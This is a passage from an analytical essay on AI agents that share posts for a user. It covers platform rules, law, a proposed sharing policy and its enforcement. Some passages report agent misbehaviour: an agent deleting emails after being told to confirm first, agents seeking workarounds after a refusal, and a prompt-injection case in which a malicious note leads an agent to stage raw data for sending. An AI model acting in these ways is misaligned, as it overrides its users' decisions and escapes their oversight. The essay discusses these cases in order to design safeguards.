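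In its developer guidelines, X also requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in their bio and link to an account that a person manages. This suits a weather bot, but it is unclear how it applies when a person and an agent take turns on one account. The guidelines also forbid developers to infer X users' political beliefs, except perhaps for aggregate research. An agent that tries to be loyal to the nurse by working out her views on asylum from her old posts may therefore break X's rules.

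### Reposting is easier than adding context

X's developer interface is more restrictive than its written rules. Since 23 February 2026, software on X's ordinary plans can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the replying account. Cubbins, writing for the technology site PiunikaWeb, reports that Enterprise customers and public utility apps are exempt, and that people can still type replies themselves. On 20 April, X also removed likes, follows and quote posts from its self-serve plans, according to *変更履歴*, its Japanese changelog. X's *Create or Edit Post*, a reference page for developers, confirms that quoting requires an Enterprise plan. Plain reposts still worked in August, according to the software vendor OpenTweet (2026).

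| What the agent could do with Item B | X's written rules | Self-serve developer plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like it | Forbidden | Unavailable |
| Repost it unchanged | Allowed, but not in bulk | Available in August 2026 |
| Quote it with a comment | Allowed, but not in bulk | Unavailable |
| Reply to it | Allowed with X's approval, if the author has invited a reply | Available only if the author has mentioned or quoted the account |
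| Write a new post about it | Allowed, unless the topic is trending | Available |

An agent on a self-serve plan can therefore repost Item B but can't quote it to add that conviction rates are the same inside and outside the hostels. It could put that in a separate post with a link to the report, but X charges $0.20 for a post with a link and $0.015 for one without. At 20 posts a day, links would raise the 30-day cost from $9 to $120. X introduced the reply limit to reduce spam, and it probably helps, but the limits and prices together make it easier for an agent to pass on a report than to explain it. If the agent gets around them by operating the nurse's browser, X could permanently suspend her account.

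### Who is responsible for the agent's acts?

X's new terms took effect on 9 October 2026. *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) explains that users are responsible for their use of X, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". The January terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for Posted Content* (2026), already made users responsible for what they posted or created through X, including prompts and outputs. The new wording more clearly covers acts such as a repost, where the agent writes nothing. The practical change may be small, since X's automation rules already held users responsible for what connected apps do.

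These terms are an agreement between the nurse and X. Under them, X can suspend her account for something her agent did while she was asleep. They don't determine whether the man in Item B could sue her or whether she could recover her losses from the agent's developer.

### Enforcement so far

X's best-known action against automated accounts targeted spam. In July 2026, it removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Nikita Bier, its head of product, wrote that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" ran counter to X's mission, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) reported that Bier said most of the accounts were posting low-quality commentary about AI to build an audience and attract paid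 promotions. X wrongly flagged one user's account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after the user requested a review.

The nurse isn't a spammer, but an agent that acts on her standing instruction also has no human in the loop. If X applied Bier's principle consistently, she could probably keep an agent that drafts posts for her approval but not one that picks and publishes them itself.

*X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a newer method, in which X asks a user for a selfie video or a Face ID or Touch ID scan when its systems suspect that a bot runs the account. This may catch accounts with nobody behind them. The nurse would pass in seconds and could then hand the account back to her agent, so the check can't show whether she has read anything the agent shared.

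*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is also developing labels that tell readers whether and how AI helped make a post. Such a label might identify a comment that the agent wrote about Item A. But a repost of a journalist's article contains no AI text to detect, so readers would still not learn that software chose it.

Meanwhile, X promotes its own agent. *X launches Grok Bot rewards program to showcase AI utility* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that xAI launched Grok Bot in August 2026 and that X now rewards selected users who publish useful templates for it. Grok Bot can search posts, read the user's timeline and check mentions, according to *Grok Bot works with X* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an interface X opened the same month that lets companies build automated customer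 service agents. X doesn't object to agents in general. Its limits on other companies' agents reduce spam, but they could also protect its own product from competition.

### How other platforms differ

LinkedIn is stricter. Its user agreement forbids unauthorised bots from creating, commenting on, liking or sharing posts, so the nurse would need a tool that LinkedIn has approved.

In 2018 Meta stopped letting apps publish to personal Facebook profiles, but it offers official tools that let them post to Facebook Pages, professional Instagram accounts and Threads. Its spam rules prohibit posting, sharing or engaging at very high frequencies, whether by hand or automatically.

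Bluesky advises developers that a bot should like, repost or reply to other people's posts only if they have tagged it. The nurse's agent could therefore write its own post about Item A, but arguably couldn't repost the newspaper's post about it unless the newspaper had tagged the agent.

Reddit's developer documentation allows software to pass on a vote that a person has decided to cast, but not to decide how to vote. If a platform applied this rule to reposts, the nurse's agent could share Item B on her orders but couldn't choose it under a standing instruction. Reddit also lets each community's volunteer moderators ban bots or political news altogether.

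### What platform rules leave undecided

If the nurse has consented to automated reposts and her agent shares one accurate crime report a day through X's official interface, the posts are unlikely to count as spam. X also forbids automated activity that promotes abuse, harassment or hateful conduct. That rule would cover an insulting comment about refugees, but would probably not cover a neutral court report. X's ban on posting private information doesn't obviously apply either, because a court convicted the man in public.

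The rules also don't clearly cover many agents making the same choice. X prohibits an app from posting identical content across multiple accounts, so a vendor couldn't publish the same comment on Item B for a thousand customers. It is less clear that those customers' agents would break the rule if each reposted the newspaper's own post, and even less clear if the agents came from different vendors but all ran on the same model.

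### European duties for platforms and users

The EU's Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to civic discourse, elections and public security. Lawful posts can also cause such harm. Platforms must consider how their ranking systems contribute to these risks and whether people manipulate the service, including through automated use. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they identify.

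If agents reposted the same enraging stories in huge numbers, X might have to assess the effect even if every story were true. It could respond by changing its ranking or slowing automated reposts. But the Act doesn't require it to remove lawful posts, and Article 34 also lists harm to freedom of expression and media pluralism among the risks to assess. If X limited the reach of the hospital story to keep people calm, it would have to consider that harm too.

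It is uncertain how strictly regulators will apply this to lawful posts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. That decision offers little guidance on divisive but true posts.

These duties fall on platforms, but the EU's AI Act can also apply to people who use AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required them to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

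If the nurse's agent only reposts Item A, it generates no text to disclose. If it publishes its own summary without showing her, the exception doesn't apply because nobody reviewed it. If she approves the summary first and takes responsibility for it, she probably doesn't have to mention AI. Article 50 itself doesn't specify how carefully she must read the summary, so someone who approves drafts in seconds might qualify for the exception, although readers would learn little from knowing about such a review.

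The nurse may not have to disclose even an unreviewed summary. The Act's disclosure duty does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. This exemption probably covers an ordinary private account, but is less likely to cover one she uses to sell nursing courses. The companies that build such agents must also make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. That requirement matters more when the agent answers her followers than when it reposts an article.

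### Why governments can rarely restrict true speech

The First Amendment prevents American governments from restricting most speech. A ban on sharing accurate but divisive reports would depend on what the reports say, so courts would uphold it only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, a test few laws pass. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not penalise a broadcaster for accurately reporting a rape victim's name from public court records. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), it held that states could not punish newspapers for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance, unless the punishment served a state interest of the highest order.

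These cases give the nurse strong protection if she shares Item B. They also make it hard for officials to ban true reports that embarrass them, which could include Item A if the hospital is public. Courts would apply an easier test to a law that limited the speed of automated posting regardless of subject, but the law would still have to leave people adequate ways to speak.

European law allows more restrictions, but they must have a legal basis and be necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) that freedom of expression includes ideas that offend, shock or disturb. Many European countries punish public incitement to hatred against ethnic or religious groups. An accurate report of a court case would not usually count as incitement, though an angry comment on it might.

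The First Amendment also protects platforms from governments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts for a feed such as Facebook's, and that Texas could not interfere just to get a better balance of views. X can therefore ban the nurse's agent without violating her First Amendment rights. A law requiring platforms to admit certified agents, as Zhang and Xu propose, might face a challenge on the same grounds.

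The majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. The same doubt applies to the nurse's reposts. If she tells her agent to repost Item A, the choice is clearly hers, but if the agent reposts it when she has never heard of the story, it is harder to call the repost her speech. Her followers' interest in receiving the report and the newspaper's interest in reaching them would still be good reasons to protect the repost.

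### Does Section 230 protect the nurse and the developer?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents American courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It can therefore protect people who repost. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court ruled that a woman who had posted another person's allegedly defamatory article to newsgroups was not liable for it. If the report about the hospital turned out to contain a false accusation, the nurse would have a strong defence for reposting it unchanged.

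That defence doesn't cover what she adds. Anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing a statement counts as a provider of it. If the agent writes that a named manager "let patients die to save money", the nurse can't blame the newspaper for those words. She could argue that the developer's model wrote them, and the developer could reply that she told the agent to post in her name. Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility in such cases.

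It is also unclear whether Section 230 protects the developer when its agent only selects a post. The law covers providers of software that picks, chooses or forwards content, a description that fits the agent well. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as its own speech and allowed a lawsuit over them to continue. Another appeals court gave Facebook's ranking more protection in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). If choosing what to recommend counts as the company's own speech, a developer might lose protection when its agent chooses Item B. The developer would have a better argument for protection if the nurse had ordered the repost, because the choice would have been hers.

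### California's bot disclosure law

California has prohibited some undisclosed bots since July 2019. The law applies to anyone who uses a bot to interact with a person in California and intends both to mislead that person about its being a bot and to deceive them about the content, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

The nurse's agent would rarely fall under this law. A bot account is one where a person produces none or almost none of the activity, so an account on which she still posts regularly may not qualify. She also probably isn't trying to deceive anyone to make a sale or win an election. The law might apply to a candidate whose agent posts reports of hostel crimes all day while pretending to be a concerned neighbour. Even then, the candidate could comply by disclosing that the account is a bot, and could keep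 posting the same reports.

### When accurate posts can still create liability

Privacy is an obvious risk for a nurse. If her agent can read her messages, it might add a detail about a patient on her ward to its post on Item A. Even if the detail is true, publishing it could breach her duty of confidentiality, and she could lose her job. Luo and colleagues found that about a third of the agents they studied revealed sensitive information about their owners, which suggests that such mistakes are a realistic concern.

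European privacy law can also apply to Item B. EU data protection rules give special protection to information about criminal convictions, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption for household activities doesn't cover information published to an indefinite number of people online. Exemptions for journalism can extend to people who aren't professional journalists, so sharing a newspaper's report just after the trial is probably low-risk. An agent that keeps reposting the man's name years after he has served his sentence would be harder to defend.

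Repetition can also turn accurate posts into harassment. If the agent reposts the report every week and tags the man's employer each time, a court might consider the posts a campaign against him. Many harassment offences require intent or at least knowledge, which the nurse may not have if she never looks at her account. She will find it harder to claim ignorance once the man has written asking her to stop.

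People who delegate an account to another person can be liable for defamation too. In *Monir v. Wood* (2018), the English High Court held the chairman of a local branch of the UK Independence Party liable for a false and defamatory tweet that a colleague had posted from the branch's account. The colleague was human, so the case doesn't settle whether the same applies when software writes the post.

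A post can also be defamatory even if every statement in it is accurate, when together the statements imply something false. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), Tennessee's Supreme Court considered a newspaper report that a woman had found her husband at Mrs Nichols's home and shot Mrs Nichols. The article left out that Mrs Nichols's own husband and two neighbours were also there. Readers could conclude that Mrs Nichols was having an affair, and the court held that the truth of the individual statements was not a complete defence.

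A one-sided series of accurate reports about hostel crime misleads in a similar way, but the residents would almost certainly lose a defamation case in the United States. Claimants normally have to show that the statement is about them individually, and a false impression of 2,000 people is too general. The nurse therefore faces more legal risk from an agent that misleads readers about one hospital manager than from one that misleads them about every refugee in town.

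## How could a sharing policy for agents be written?

A sharing policy is the set of rules an agent uses to decide whether to share a post, add context, ask the user or hold back. Platform rules and the law don't settle how an agent should handle most accurate posts, so the developer and the user have to decide that between them. They could try a single rule, and five candidates have some merit, but each fails in some cases.

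### Five simple policies

The table shows what the nurse's agent would do under each rule if she had given only her standing instruction.

| Policy | Item A, the hospital | Item B, the hostel resident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey the user in everything lawful | No answer, because she has ordered nothing specific | No answer |
| Never amplify divisive content | Share, unless a party makes it a campaign issue | Hold back |
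| Match the user's past rate | Share if she used to share such stories | Hold back, since she never did |
| Let the user set a level | Share at most levels | Share only at a high level |
| Choose by bridging score | Share once people on both sides approve | Hold back, since the two sides would probably disagree about it |

A policy of obeying the user doesn't tell the agent what to do when the user has given no instruction. Even when there is one, the hostel residents bear the consequences of a decision they had no part in. A defender could answer that the nurse can repost Item B by hand in seconds, so a refusal would protect nobody and would put the developer's judgement above hers. That argument is convincing for a single post but less convincing for a hundred, because few people would spend an evening doing by hand what an agent does in a minute.

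A ban on divisive content would spare the residents, but it would also let the corrupt mayor's supporters suppress a true story by getting angry about it. The best reply is that people could still share the story themselves because the ban binds only agents, but the rule wouldn't require anyone to tell the nurse that the story exists.

An agent that matched the user's past rate of sharing divisive posts would share the same mixture as she did, which seems neutral, but that rate is hard to estimate. If she has shared 200 posts and none was about asylum, her true rate for that topic could still be as high as about 1.5% (roughly 3 ÷ 200, the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, an agent that shared 20 posts a day would post about asylum about twice a week. Models also tend to exaggerate the people they imitate, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes five such distortions.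 The most serious objection is that her past may be a poor guide, because she may have shared angry stories only because the ranking kept showing them to her. A developer could partly address this by capping such posts at the number she used to share, instead of matching her rate.

One possible compromise is to let the user set a level. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a similar approach with 113 Americans who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants judged every action, and some judged only those that a model passed on to them. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or publishing information.

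People who set rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who judged every action blocked 60%. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. One of these was a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Of the 31 rule-setters who had to decide about it, 15 approved, compared with 7 of the 34 people who judged every action. This comparison is loose because only rule-setters who had chosen "ask" saw the question, and the experiment can't show why the rule-setters approved so many actions. But the results suggest that many people given a setting will use it to put off the decision. Users who compete for followers also have a reason to set the level high. Careful defaults can help people who put off the decision, but competition for followers calls for a ceiling that applies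 to everybody.

A bridging score can't help with a new post, which has no ratings yet. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to slow people down on social media, concludes that even Community Notes came too late to change how far posts spread, although people shared a post much less once it had a note. A bridging rule would also let each side block unwelcome truths about itself. A bridging score is better used to choose what to add to a story, such as the note on Item B about conviction rates.

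### A combined procedure

A better policy would follow the user's specific instructions, share about as many contentious posts as the user did before, and let the user change most settings. It would also need checks on truth and context, which none of the five rules includes. The procedure below is a sketch with illustrative thresholds, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Check the source and the claim. The agent reads the full report and looks for confirmation in a court record, an official document or a newsroom that did its own reporting. It doesn't share a claim it finds to be false. It shares an unconfirmed claim only if the user orders it after hearing that it is unconfirmed.
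2. Check for missing context. The agent looks for numbers, comparisons, dates and later events that would change what a reader concludes. It also checks what the account has already shared about the same group.
3. Establish whether the user ordered this act. An order identifies the post. Anything more general counts as a standing instruction, even if the agent predicts that she would approve.
4. Score hostility to a group from 0 to 3, judging the likely effect on this account's followers. A post scores 0 if it criticises only what particular people or institutions did, 1 if it mentions a group where the group matters to the story, 2 if it invites readers to blame a whole group for what some members did, and 3 if it urges readers to exclude or harm the group.
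5. Choose the outcome from the table.

| Score | The user ordered this post | She gave only a standing instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Share | Share, but ask first if the subject is new to the account or could get her into trouble |
| 1 | Share | Share with context, but ask first in the same cases |
| 2 | Offer context, then do as she decides | Ask if she already posts about the subject, otherwise hold back and report it |
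| 3 | Warn her and ask her to confirm | Hold back and report it |

To share with context, the agent puts the missing fact in the same post. If the platform doesn't let it quote, the agent can write its own post with a link. If it asks the user and gets no answer within a day, it holds the post back. Once a week it sends the user a short report of the posts it held back, with links so she can share any of them herself.

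Different people should control different settings.

| Setting | Who sets it | What the user may change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence needed for posts the agent picks | Developer | She may demand more, but not less |
| Subjects the agent may raise | User, starting from her own past posts | Anything |
| Score at which the agent asks | Developer, starting at 2 | She may lower it, or raise it to 3 for subjects she names |
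| Posts scoring 2 or more that the agent picks each week | Developer, starting at the number she used to share | She may raise it as far as the platform's ceiling |
| The platform's ceiling | Platform | Nothing |
| Context for one-sided series about a social group | Developer | Nothing |
| Record of what the agent held back | Developer | How often she sees it, but not whether the agent keeps it |

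The agent also does nothing that the law or the platform forbids, whatever the user prefers. This division resembles the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec. The platform has to set the ceiling, because a developer that set a low one on its own would lose customers to its rivals. The fixed limits apply only to the agent, so the nurse can always post by hand.

### Running Items A and B through it

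Suppose the agent traces the newspaper's report on the hospital to the regulator's findings, so the claim passes. The regulator gives the dates of the deaths, which the report leaves out. The nurse hasn't ordered a repost, and the story scores 0 because it criticises managers for what they did. Sharing it could still get her into trouble if she works at the hospital, so the agent asks her first. Its message should say in two or three lines what the report alleges, who confirmed it, when the deaths happened and why the agent is asking. If she agrees, the agent shares the report and adds the dates.

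The court record confirms Item B, but the story omits that hostel residents commit assault no more often than other people in the town. It scores 2 because naming the hostel encourages readers to blame everyone who lives there. The user has never posted about asylum, so the agent holds the story back and lists it in the weekly report. If she tells the agent to repost it, the agent shows her the assault figures, offers to include them, and posts the story with or without them, as she prefers.

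Somebody who wants hostels closed might call this politically biased in favour of refugees. One way to check is to swap the people in the stories. If the agent then treats the stories differently, the policy is biased. If the company running the hostel had concealed assaults on its residents, the agent should treat that story like Item A. If a court convicted a local man of attacking a refugee and the report pointedly named his church, the story should score 2, like Item B.

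### Three harder cases

A campaigner runs an account about deaths in police custody. Her profile says so, and she has told her agent to share every confirmed case. Many of these posts invite readers to blame police officers in general, so they score 2. The agent shares them without asking, up to the platform's ceiling, because she has named the subject, raised her threshold to 3, and always posted about little else. It still checks each case and notes, for instance, when an inquest hasn't reached a conclusion. An agent working for a police union should get the same freedom to share reports of attacks on officers.

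The policy's fixed limit on one-sided series doesn't apply to the campaigner because it covers groups that people belong to through ancestry, religion, disability or circumstances such as seeking asylum. Police officers choose their job and hold powers that the public has to be able to scrutinise. Leaving them out of the limit is a moral choice, and officers who feel that the campaigner misrepresents them may reasonably object to it. The developer should publish this choice so that people can argue about it.

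**An election night.** At 11 pm a newspaper accurately reports that one party leads by 54% to 46% with a fifth of the votes counted. Suppose the remaining votes split 47% to 53% against it. Its final share will be

0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 47% = 48.4%,

so it will lose. Followers who saw only the early lead may suspect fraud when it disappears. Step 2 catches the problem, because a reader needs to know how many votes remain and whether they come from different places. The agent can add this to the post, but if it can't find out, it should wait.

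Asking the nurse works badly here, because the story may be wrong or pointless by the time she wakes up. But waiting can also do harm. If a flood has forced a polling station to move, her followers need to know before voting ends. A message like that from the election authority scores 0, and the agent should share it at once. During the count, the developer could have agents hold back every post scoring 2 or more that the user hasn't explicitly ordered, whichever party it helps, and could announce beforehand when the pause will end. Facebook did something broadly similar after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Garland and colleagues recount that it reduced political content in feeds and made political posts harder to share. Such a pause would also suit anyone who had really tampered with ballots and hoped the story would die overnight, so agents should still carry out explicit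 orders to share.

A user gives her agent links to a hundred reports of crimes by asylum seekers across the country and tells it to post every one. All the reports are accurate. An agent that judged each post separately would publish them all.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, study a similar problem in office work. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file. The recipient and the action are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

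In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests using one of four approval screens. With a bare prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. Another screen presented the same facts as the log but summed up their combined effect in one statement, and people approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several steps, each of these two groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

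The nurse's agent could borrow the idea by showing a running total before it posts, such as "All 100 reports are about asylum seekers, who receive 2% of such convictions" (an invented figure). This would help a user who hadn't noticed the pattern, but the nurse probably intends it, so the agent has to rely on the fixed limit. It offers to post the series with the comparison attached to each post. If she refuses, it returns the links and explains why it won't post them.

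She could fairly complain that a company is interfering with lawful speech, but she can still post all hundred reports herself. The agent would have to post the comparison just as readily if it reflected badly on asylum seekers, for example if they received 4% of convictions while making up 2% of the population. The limit is weakest where no reliable figure exists, because the agent can then say only that the reports are a selection.

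### Does making people pause help?

The combined policy relies on interrupting people before they share, an approach that several platforms have tried. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a six-week Twitter experiment in 2021 with 219,052 users who had written at least one reply that software rated as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review such a reply before sending it. They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Overall, they posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, without replying less in general. But people became more likely to ignore the prompt each time they saw it, even though Twitter showed it at most twice a day.

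Reminders to think about accuracy have smaller effects in the field. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* describes a 2023 study of ads with such reminders. Among people who had shared misinformation before, the ads reduced further sharing by 2.6% on Facebook, measured over only an hour, and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. In an experiment in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), 66% to 78% of people who had chosen to share disinformation still wanted to after a prompt to reconsider.

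These results don't apply well to Items A and B. A reminder about accuracy doesn't give anyone a reason to withhold an accurate report. Twitter's prompt was meant for people who write in anger, but the nurse hasn't written anything and may be calm. An agent doesn't get angry, so delaying it helps only if somebody uses the time to check something.

A more useful model is a form that the neighbourhood network Nextdoor introduced in 2016 for reports of suspicious people. It reminded users to describe behaviour, and if they mentioned race, it also required details such as clothing and hair before they could continue. According to Garland and colleagues, Nextdoor found that racial profiling fell by 75%, but users abandoned 50% more reports, some of which may have been worth making. Nextdoor never published the study, though former employees confirmed it. The form worked by requiring specific missing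 information, and step 2 is meant to do the same. *Self-certification* tested a method that lets people share only posts they have first marked as true. A similar rule could require the agent to record how it confirmed a claim before posting it.

### Will users read what they approve?

If the agent asks for permission too often, the nurse will stop reading its requests. The largest set of figures on this is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. Users of that agent approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for a change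 to its own product, and testers who knew they weren't working on a real project may have been careless. But independent work also finds fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to choose "always allow", and in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts. So a long run of approvals on the nurse's account is poor evidence of what she wants.

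People take some questions more seriously than others. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans differ from single commands in many ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the format matters. It still seems sensible for the agent to ask the nurse once a week which subjects she wants to cover, and to ask about individual posts only when necessary. At 20 posts a day, she would have to answer 140 questions a week to approve everything. If the agent asked only about the 14% of posts that the detector in the earlier example would flag, she would answer about 20, which may still be too many.

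*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that asking the user only when the risk is high is the one method that promises both little fatigue and good protection, but as of May, it had found no product that did this. Anthropic's automatic check, which became the default in August, comes close because it lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones.

The agent also has to understand what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a user denies a request. If the nurse refuses to let an agent repost Item B, it might write its own post about the conviction instead. Her refusal should apply to sharing the story in any form.

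### Enforcing the policy while the agent runs

A developer could write the policy into the agent's instructions. OpenClaw's default instructions, which Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, already contain part of such a policy, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally". But Yan reports that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her emails anyway.

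Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week with different instructions. Changing an agent's personality description affected its behaviour far more than changing its operating rules. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across personalities, but only from 66 to 93 across operating rules. One agent whose rules told it to check every action for accuracy and safety posted in 11 communities, while an agent with default rules posted in eight. The researchers didn't measure whether agents broke their rules, so these results only hint that written rules are a weak control and that telling an agent to be "bold" could outweigh careful rules.

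A stronger method puts a separate program between the agent and the platform. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a small language for such rules. Each one names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. Their example makes an agent ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. A rule for one cell of the sharing table could look like this, where an exclamation mark means "not":

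```
rule @ask_before_contentious_repost
trigger Repost
check
  !ordered_by_user
  user_posts_about_subject
  hostility_score_is(2)
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

When the agent tries to repost something, the program checks all three conditions and, if they hold, stops and asks the user. Because the program enforces the rule, the agent can't reason its way around it. Wang and colleagues found that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and added only milliseconds of delay, though they didn't test them on posting. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that fixed checks before an action can also help an agent finish its task by stopping mistakes it couldn't undo. To catch a one-sided series of posts, the program also needs a record of earlier ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system whose rules can depend on earlier events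 and on the actions of several agents.

The weak point is the hostility score. Software can reliably tell whether an amount exceeds $100, but a language model has to supply the hostility score, and a strict rule will enforce the model's mistakes. Rules in plain words have the same problem. *SkillHarness* (2026) includes sample rules for agents on Reddit, one of which forbids posts with misleading titles, but someone or something still has to decide which titles are misleading.

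Current products fall short of this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for user permissions and found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement. The five commercial agents they tried tended either to ask for permission constantly or to let a model decide with little explanation.

### Recording what the user delegated

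If the agent works through the nurse's own login, the platform can't tell her actions from the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent acting for her. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says outsiders should also be able to verify what the user has permitted.

Payment systems show how exact such a permission can be. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's protocol for agent payments, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. It also mentions an extension that makes each mandate usable only once. If the nurse ordered a repost of Item B, she could tap to sign a similar permission for that one post. The agent couldn't use it to share the story again next week or to share a different one.

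A standing instruction needs a more detailed permit that lists the types of action the agent may take, the subjects it may cover, the number of actions allowed per week and an expiry date. The agent doesn't have to hold the user's login. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and carries out only the operations the user has authorized. That would make the checks hard to skip. Zhang and Xu would also require that the user can withdraw the permission.

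Permits could also help other people by letting a platform keep separate counts of the reposts users ordered and those their agents chose, which would make the totals less misleading. But a permit doesn't prove that the nurse understood what she agreed to, and an agent that operates her browser could bypass the permit system.

### How the policy fails

People will learn to game the scores. A campaigner who learns that a score of 2 triggers a question can write calmer headlines until the posts score 1. Calmer headlines are an improvement, but a hundred calm reports about one minority are still a misleading selection. Others will try to raise a score. The hospital's managers could encourage people to complain that Item A attacks immigrant doctors, hoping that agents will treat it as hostile. The agent can resist this by scoring only the report and ignoring the quarrel around it, although the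 quarrel is sometimes evidence of how followers will react.

The policy can also favour one political side. Suppose the model wrongly scores 5% of harmless posts from left-leaning sources as a 2, and 10% of those from right-leaning sources. If an agent considers 400 harmless posts from each side and the user never answers its questions, 20 left-leaning posts and 40 right-leaning posts will go unshared. The developer can't fix this by making the agent withhold the same number from each side, because one side may really have published more hostile posts that month. The context check can also be biased. An agent that searches hard for mitigating facts about refugees but not about hospital managers will look careful while favouring refugees. It should look for the same things every time, such as numbers, comparisons and dates.

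Users who find the policy annoying can switch to a less careful agent from another company. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Someone who wants followers may be just as impatient with an agent that keeps asking about context. The platform's ceiling removes part of the reward for switching, but only for agents that the platform can detect. A developer can make switching less tempting by making the careful agent pleasant to use, mostly by having it ask fewer questions.

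The failure that users are least likely to notice happens before step 1. If the agent picks 20 candidates from a feed of 1,000 posts, the weekly report can list the few it considered and held back, but a list of the 980 it never considered would be too long for anyone to read. Item A could be among those 980. The report could instead name a few widely covered stories that the agent passed over and count the rest by subject. That would at least show the nurse that her agent had skipped every story about her local hospital.

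## How could such a policy be audited?

The nurse can't easily find out what her agent ignored, and with only one agent, she can't compare it with others. An outside auditor could do both. The auditor would need to check that the agent follows its stated policy, treats political sides alike, and doesn't amplify more outrage than its user would.

### Measuring whether an agent adds outrage

An agent that shares more of everything will also share more outrage, so a simple count of angry posts is a poor measure. A better one compares how readily the agent shares divisive posts with how readily it shares calmer ones, then divides the result by the same figure for the user before she delegated her account:

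amplification ratio = (agent's share rate for divisive posts ÷ agent's share rate for matched calmer posts) ÷ (user's share rate for divisive posts ÷ user's share rate for matched calmer posts)

A share rate is the number of posts shared divided by the number seen. Suppose that before delegating, the nurse shared 10 of the 1,000 divisive posts she saw and 20 of the 1,000 matched calmer posts she saw. Her agent then sees 1,000 of each and shares 60 divisive posts and 80 calmer ones.

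(6% ÷ 8%) ÷ (1% ÷ 2%) = 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5

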